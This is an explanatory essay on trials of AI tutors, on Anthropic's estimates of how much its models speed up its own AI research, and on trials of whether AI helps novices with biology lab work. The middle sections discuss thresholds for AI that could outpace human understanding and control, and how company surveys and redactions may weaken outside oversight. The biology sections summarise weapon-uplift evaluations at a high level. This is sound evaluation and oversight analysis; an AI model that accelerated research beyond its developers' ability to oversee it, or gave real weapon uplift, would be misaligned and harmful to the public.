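Three larger trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors in normal teaching. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a Gemini chatbot feature that mostly answers students with questions. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the practice website Khan Academy, in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

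| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Google, with the education group Fab AI | Independent economists | The university that built the assistant |
| Students | 1,763 in 48 classrooms | Remedial mathematics students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Control group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
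| Outcome | Mathematics test from an outside firm | The district's regular mathematics test | Final course grades |
| Was AI absent from the test? | Presumably | Presumably | Not necessarily, since grades can include homework |
| Use | About 15 hours in eight weeks | The typical student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | −0.37 among sections of the same course |

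### Sierra Leone

Teachers built Gemini into half of their mathematics lessons. They set the goals, wrote prompts for students to type, put students in pairs at a shared tablet or computer, and led a class discussion afterwards. All the teachers had the same training, and many taught both classes that used Gemini and classes that did not. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside firm, scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

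The result is less certain than is usual with this many students, because Google randomly assigned whole classrooms, and students who share a teacher tend to do well or badly together. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, about 0.23 either side of the estimate. If Google had randomly assigned students individually, the interval for the 1,423 who took both tests would have extended only about 0.10 either side. The control group also started ahead, and the main analysis adjusted for that. Without the adjustment, the gain was 0.22 and not statistically significant.

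The gain came entirely from grade 8, where it was about 0.35. In grade 7, the Gemini classrooms did slightly worse than the others (−0.08). Only 16 classrooms were in grade 7, so the loss may be due to chance, but the trial provides no evidence of a benefit at that age.

Ordinary lessons are also a weak comparison. The Gemini classes got new devices and a new lesson routine, and teachers described students rushing to class, so some of the improvement could have come from excitement. A control group with the same tablets and conventional mathematics software would have shown what the AI added. Google accepts that its trial tested the software together with the teachers' work and the rest of the package.

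Google told the public in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that students had gained the equivalent of 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. The conversion uses average progress in low- and middle-income countries, and these figures imply that a school year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. Applying the conversion to the ends of the confidence interval gives a range of about two months to three years. The conversion also varies from place to place. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on an Arizona study whose sponsor equated 0.11 standard deviations with three months of learning. At that rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would be about seven months.

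### Tennessee

Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low followed students who were behind in mathematics. Within each school, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the daily remedial session. In 14 of the 18 schools, the control grades used other practice software. This is a harder test than Google's because the comparison was mostly with similar software.

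The gains were about as large as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without any AI, so the trial can't show that the tutor caused them. A large contribution from the tutor is also unlikely given how students used it. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but they messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, but the researchers saw no change in how much students used it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat the issue is that most students don't use it as a tutor.

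Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, preferred a larger estimate. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he chose to "anchor on" 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of a full year's participation in the second and more successful year. This is a fair guide to what a student who stays in the program might gain, since the lower figures include students who had improved enough to leave. But it is an estimate of the whole program's effect, not the AI's. The researchers had also registered Tennessee's annual state test as a joint primary outcome, but their August 2026 paper did not yet include its results.

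### Maryland

The Maryland result looks like strong evidence of harm. The university's provost asked for a trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, and Liu's team randomly assigned it to 15 of 30 instructors. Those instructors' students got lower grades, and the students' participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

The difficulty is that hardly anyone used the assistant. About 40% of those who tried it did so in a single session, as Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out. Suppose that the assistant lowered only the grades of the 15% who opened it. To reduce the average by 0.37 standard deviations, it would have had to lower theirs by

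0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

A few sessions with a chatbot cannot plausibly cause a loss of that size, which would move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

Something else must have lowered the grades. Instructors with the assistant may have taught or answered questions differently. The drop may also be due to chance, because instructors grade and run their course pages differently, and with 15 in each group, a few strict ones could greatly affect the result. When the researchers included all the courses, some of which they had matched only with similar ones, the loss was 0.29, which was significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. Students in both groups could also use ChatGPT or any other AI, so the trial did not compare AI with no AI.

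The study also tested little tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors ended the term with that mode on. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the provost as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put the wider release on hold.

Two other university experiments found gains. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 students prepare for an exam and paid them for good results. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook, and students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read first. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026)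 reports a gain of 0.32 (interval 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. That trial relied mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, which measure learning much better than course grades do.

### Why the results differ

How much students used the tutor explains some of the difference. In Sierra Leone, students spent the lesson using the tutor, and a teacher was there to make sure they did. In Tennessee, students had to do the practice but could choose whether to ask for help. Only about 5% of students use a typical program as much as its makers recommend, which education researchers call the "five-percent problem". LA School Report describes another AI tutor that students were supposed to use for two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

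Looking only at students who used a tutor properly can mislead, because keen students might have scored higher anyway, as with Lumosity's most active customers. For example, in the Arizona study, which Liu also worked on, middle schoolers who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who solved fewer.

The control groups also matter. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, particularly in rural areas, so ordinary lessons there leave more room for improvement. Oreopoulos and Low note that practice software generally raises mathematics scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, and by more where it replaces especially weak teaching. The type of student may also have affected the results. In Sierra Leone, students who were already strong in mathematics gained most, while the Tennessee trial enrolled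 only students who were behind.

Requiring students to use a tutor may not be enough. In a separate experiment with one class in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues varied whether students had to consult the AI after a mistake. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but the effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

### Claims that AI weakens thinking

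Some critics go further and argue that relying on AI damages people's ability to think. They often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers put 54 adults from universities around Boston into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions over several months while scalp electrodes recorded their brain's electrical activity. Activity in different parts of the brain was most closely coordinated in people who wrote unaided and least in ChatGPT users. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

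The difference in recall is large, and it makes sense that people remember less of what they did not write themselves. But it concerns memory of one essay, not a general ability. The brain recordings are even weaker evidence about ability, because anyone who gets help with a task will probably do less mental work during it. A person using a calculator does less arithmetic, but that doesn't show they have become worse at it.

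In a fourth session, the researchers took ChatGPT away from the people who had been using it, to test whether their thinking had suffered. Only 18 people came back, and they switched conditions. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker coordination when writing unaided than the unaided group had shown in its later sessions. Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone, education researchers at the University of South Australia, objected in The Conversation that the unaided group had by then written three essays that way, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. The difference could therefore be a practice effect. Even a fair comparison would have been very imprecise, because with nine people in each group, the formula used for the invented memory-game trial gives an interval of about 14 points either side of the estimate on an IQ-style scale.

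The researchers are partly to blame for how people read the study, since their subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt". But on the project's website they asked journalists not to report that AI makes people stupid or causes "brain rot". Commentators have been less careful. In *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, the newsletter writer L O L G O P (2026) quoted a summary of what appears to be this study as evidence against AI in schools, though its participants were adults and it did not test what they had learned about any subject.

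Rismanchian's 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* concerns mathematics word problems. FutureEd quotes Rismanchian as worrying that "cognitive surrender" might be happening in "writing, science, everything." This is reasonable to investigate, but evidence about word problems does not establish that it is happening in other subjects.

The Turkish exam and Anthropic's trial, in which developers who had used AI scored lower on a comprehension test, are better evidence of harm than the brain recordings because they measured what people could do on their own. Both found losses in the material people had just been working on, which is the reverse of near transfer. A general decline in thinking would be the reverse of far transfer. Twenty sessions of working-memory training mostly failed to produce far transfer, so it would be surprising if writing three short essays with ChatGPT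 had a bigger effect on general thinking.

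## Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration

Trials of tutors and coding assistants compare people who have AI with people who don't. Anthropic can't compare itself with an identical company working without its models, so it has estimated how much they speed up its research from staff surveys, counts of code and benchmark trends. The figures for 2026 alone range from "well short of" a doubling to a factor of twelve, partly because they measure different things.

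### Why a low figure can be convenient

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangers from its models, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could leave people unable to understand or control what the company is building. Anthropic would reach the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if capabilities began to improve twice as fast, with two years of ordinary progress in one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the policy says this doubling "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. For the doubling to count, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

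Once it passes the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to watch for threats from its own staff and models, and do ambitious security research. A low estimate delays this work and the awkward questions it would raise.

A high estimate could also help Anthropic attract investors and sell Claude to programmers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock-market filing as presenting AI that improves itself as the core business plan, and investors in such a plan would want to hear that it is working. Readers therefore can't correct for the company's interests by assuming that its figures are always too high or always too low.

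### Sixteen members of staff

In late 2025, Anthropic asked fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 how much more productive the model made them. The median answer was twofold and the mean was over threefold, according to a thread by wunan on the forum LessWrong. A mean so far above the median implies that a few people reported very large gains. One commenter did not believe the figures, citing METR's first trial, in which programmers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed.

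In February 2026, Anthropic instead asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic relied heavily on the survey because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. In its February risk report, the company wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

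METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who each put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option below 1%.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its introduction said that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

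Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. These explanations may be right, and METR, which read summaries of the conversations, saw no sign of strong pressure. But rechecking only the worrying answers could only make the result more reassuring, because it would miss anyone among the other 11 who had misread the question in the opposite direction.

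One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as negative. METR objected and expected Anthropic to correct the report. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, 15 of 16 people put the chance below 50%.

METR also found a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation does not rule out an enormous acceleration. If AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress could speed up that much without any model replacing a researcher.

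METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. An advertiser that lacked adequate evidence when it made a claim would violate the FTC's reasonable-basis rule even if the claim proved true.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. Such a veto can create a selection effect, because readers see only the reviews that the company permits. However, Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have been able to notice if it never appeared. METR says Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

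### What a fourfold gain would mean

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, reported a fourfold productivity gain based on a poll of about 130 staff. It described the effect on overall progress as "well short of" a doubling, and estimated that a doubling would require an uplift roughly ten times larger.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objected that the fourfold figure was too vague to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several things it could mean:

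- Staff work as if they did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as making the company four times as large.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does about three-quarters of the work.

Working faster is worth much more than having more colleagues, because colleagues have to coordinate and they duplicate each other's work. The task substitution that METR described complicates the comparison with last week's work.

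Redwood took the strongest meaning, that staff do everything four times as fast, and estimated what would follow. In its rough model, progress in algorithms is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is how fast staff work and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If *L* rises to 4 and *C* stays the same, algorithms improve 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would speed up by

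2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76

That is close to Anthropic's threshold. The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, however, and Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice matters a great deal:

| Exponent on staff speed | Overall progress if staff work four times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times as fast | 5.3-fold |
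| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 3.7-fold |

Anthropic's statement implies that staff would need a roughly 40-fold speed-up. None of these exponents gives a figure that high, so Anthropic was either using a much more conservative model or treating its poll as something other than a measure of speed. Redwood asked it to say which. Redwood itself thought a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely and guessed about 1.55-fold, which in its model would make overall progress about 18% faster, so it did not dispute that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling. It objected that Anthropic had published an alarming number next to a reassuring conclusion without enough detail for anyone to reconcile them.

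In the card, Anthropic also had to explain the sudden improvement in the model's benchmark scores that gives the analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* its title. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but it admitted that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It also argued that if AI had caused the improvement, it would have been earlier models, not Mythos Preview. Redwood thought this reasoning was backward, because if weaker models had sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

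### Eight times as much code

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what this implies about a researcher's total output.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with code. In a standard economic model, the value of their work is then the square root of the product of code and everything else, as in METR's example of the engineer. Eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.83 times the value.

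The gain in value barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding as AI improved. To produce eight times the code in 17% of their time, they would have to write it 23 times as fast, which would leave them many more hours for other work, and the gain would be 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they would spend 83% of their time on it at only 4.8 times the old speed, and the gain would be 2.91-fold.

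The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time. If coding had taken a third of their time, the gain would be 2x (8^(1/3) = 2), and if it had taken a quarter, about 1.7x. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

The eightfold increase in code may also overstate the increase in useful code, because AI models can be wordy. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's first trial that programmers wrote 1.83 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for that reduces the increase to 4.4 times. In a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, the gain is then about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the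 next two quarters, after AI was already writing most of the code. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or write code because doing so has become fun.

Kwa's best guess is about a 2.5-fold gain. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and only Claude has checked the mathematics. A reader of Kwa's post reported being able to test more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

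The square-root formula would predict that the GitHub developers who wrote 17 times as much code produced about four times the value, but they released only 1.3 times as many versions of their software. Although releases are an imperfect measure of value and AI research differs from ordinary software development, the gap is another reason not to trust the formula everywhere.

With Redwood's exponent, a gain of 2.83 would make research about 1.8 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast once the contribution of larger training runs is included. Anthropic's low estimate and Kwa's high one could therefore both be right.

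### Eleven weeks inside the company

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data.

METR tracked progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they rose after that.

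| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the wider range in the second row comes from changing the analysis, including assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. As in the meta-analyses of working-memory training, an analyst's choices can matter as much as the noise in the data.

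METR offered two explanations for the figure of 1.4. Other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. If the measured earlier pace was about a quarter too low, a true ratio of 1.4 would appear as 1.9.

The estimate comes from a before-and-after comparison, so it depends on what would have happened without AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It judged that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This was a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed with each other. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If AI did cause 80%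 of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

METR concluded overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, and the team was not unanimous. News coverage left out some of this detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, although METR was unsure how far benchmark gains carry over to open-ended work.

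Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for themselves. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of progress requires roughly this speedup. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. That would require staff to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times by now because each new idea is harder to find.

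The agreement between ten and twelve is weak support for either number. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and METR treated the staff emoji polls as very loose evidence. In Redwood's model, which leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, staff working 12 times as fast would make overall progress about three times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

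METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but readers cannot check this.

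Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone doing it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. They also leave the public relying on METR's judgment, as METR complained.

METR disclosed several reasons for caution about its own position. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR could also lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

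The advantage of access was clearest with Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although 1.97 is less than 2, that would not be an adequate defense under the FTC's net-impression test.

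METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not.

Estimates based on the same index had been climbing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had put the acceleration at about 1.7 in a system card for one of its Haiku models, and that including newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders usually see only the public models, so they would have been the last to notice a lasting change.

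### A determination in a securities filing

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors on October 26 that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. It also said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On November 2 it amended the filing to disclose that it had missed such an acceleration in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

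In a second amendment on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model and the amendment concerns the company's expected progress.

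The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is sensible, because benchmark scores show only the results of research already done, and a company that waited for them could find that it had passed the threshold months earlier. But it also means relying on a forecast instead of a measurement that METR could examine.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A registration statement carries more legal risk than a system card because investors can sue over material misstatements and omissions in it. Companies therefore have good reason to disclose a danger early, even on uncertain evidence. Anthropic's lawyers may also have read the same data more cautiously than the staff who wrote the August report.

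Anthropic says it is still assessing the data and will publish more. In the filing, it does not say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It did not allow METR to publish some material, including its forecasts for future models.

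## Trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers estimate how close a model is to such a threshold with uplift trials, in which one group has AI and the other has only the internet. In most of the earlier cases, the seller wanted a trial to show an effect, but a company that wants to release its model hopes for no effect. A trial that is too small will often show no effect even if the model is dangerous.

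### Tests of planning

In January 2024 RAND, an American research organization, published a study in which small groups planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some without. RAND concluded that these models did not make such an attack by terrorists or other private groups more likely. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the study tested only how well people could plan an attack, so the conclusion may be too strong.

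OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned some people to use only the internet and the others to use the internet and GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

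The words "at most" describe an upper limit, but the study was too small to show that the limit was low. If OpenAI split the experts evenly, it compared two groups of 25. By the formula used for the invented memory-game trial, the confidence interval then extends about 0.55 standard deviations either side of the observed gain, or 8 points on an IQ-style scale. So even if the observed gain was mild, the true gain could have been much larger.

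OpenAI also used a stricter significance threshold because it had run several tests, the kind of correction that Quincy Bioscience failed to make for Prevagen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI should not have made the correction and that it led the company to understate the risk. In his view, a correction makes sense when researchers run many unrelated tests without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate.

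With 25 people in each group, for example, correcting for ten tests would raise the gap needed for significance from 0.55 to 0.79 standard deviations. This protects buyers from a seller's false claims of benefit, but it also makes it easier for a company to get a reassuring result. Marcus's objection is therefore fair for accuracy if accuracy was the main question from the start, but it would not justify searching all the measures for the most alarming one.

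Anthropic ran its own planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants with the model scored on average about 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as participants with only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, and it released the model under stricter safeguards as a precaution.

This approach puts the burden of proof on the reassuring claim, much as advertising law puts it on the seller. If a company must act whenever it cannot rule out danger, a small, uninformative trial leads to more safeguards. But outsiders can seldom check how well a company's trial supports its decision. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies. One complained that companies' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a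 week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. The experts did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, for security or commercial reasons.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

Experts disagreed about how far a lack of hands-on skill would stop an untrained person from carrying out a good plan. Earlier public trials of laboratory work had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. From June to August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

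The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using low-risk materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Active Site blocked AI websites for the internet-only group and blocked email and messaging for everyone.

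Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who judged their work did not. Active Site decided in advance that the primary outcome would be the share of people who succeeded at all three "core" tasks. It also wrote its analysis code before it learned who was in which group. After the trial, it lowered the pass mark for one task, but it still didn't know the groups, so it could not have picked a mark to favor either one. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provided some of the money and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

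| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
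| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

### The largest effect the data allow

Four of 77 people completed the core tasks with AI, and five of 76 completed them without it. This result would be unsurprising if AI gave no help (p = 0.759), but it would not be very surprising if AI helped a good deal, either. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

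A confidence interval is more useful here than the p-value, because its upper end is roughly the largest benefit that the data still allow. Readers can estimate it from the counts alone:

1. The success rates are 4/77 = 5.2% and 5/76 = 6.6%, so the difference is −1.4 percentage points.
2. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from trial to trial, is √(0.052 × 0.948/77 + 0.066 × 0.934/76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.
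3. The interval extends 1.96 × 3.8 ≈ 7.5 points either side of the difference, so it runs from about 9 points lower with AI to 6 points higher.

This formula is rough when so few people succeed. The method Hong and colleagues used works better with small counts and gives the slightly wider interval in the table. Adding that interval's upper end of 6.9 points to the internet group's 6.6% gives 13.5%, or just over double. The interval for the ratio of the two rates also accounts for uncertainty in the internet group's rate. It runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

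Whether this is reassuring depends on how big an effect would matter. When Active Site planned the trial, it assumed that 18.8% of novices would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. The interval clearly excludes a gain of that size, but not a doubling of a small rate. If 1,000 novices made the same attempt, a gain of 6.9 points would mean 69 more successes, which would not be negligible if one success could cause a disaster.

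Safety testers can avoid arguing about this after a trial by naming beforehand the smallest effect that would change their decision. They can then check whether the whole interval lies below it. Medical researchers use the same logic in *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new drug is worse than an old one by more than a fixed margin. Active Site's trial would have ruled out a dangerous effect if the margin had been 15 points, but would have been inconclusive if the margin had been a doubling.

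### Signs of modest help

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and its members who succeeded at growing cells did so sooner. Averaged over everyone, the AI group's advantage on that task was about six days (interval from one to eleven). Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who fails an early step cannot complete the later ones.

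The strongest result for a single task was in growing cells, but it just missed significance (p = 0.059). The researchers tested only for differences in AI's favor, as Parong's team did with expectations, so a conventional two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.1. They also didn't correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each task to reflect a different skill. Both choices make it easier to find an effect, which is appropriate in a trial where the worst mistake would be to miss one.

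The outcome for all three core tasks depended on very few people. The percentages in the table imply that 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, against nine in the internet group. Four of the 14 also assembled the DNA correctly, compared with five of the nine. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished all three tasks, that group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

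To use more of the data, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks combined, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79, because the model also uses results from the tasks on which the AI group did better. This is reasonable, since the single tasks had far more successes than the combined measure. But the researchers chose the model after seeing the data, and the 95% range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

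### Why AI did not help more

Models had already beaten most experts on tests of biological knowledge, so many people expected a larger effect. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

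Results on computer-based work were more positive. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours, and found that AI helped substantially. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, and 47 did the programming ones, most of whom did a single task. Some participants had experience testing AI models or writing instructions for them, so they may have got more out of the models than ordinary novices would.

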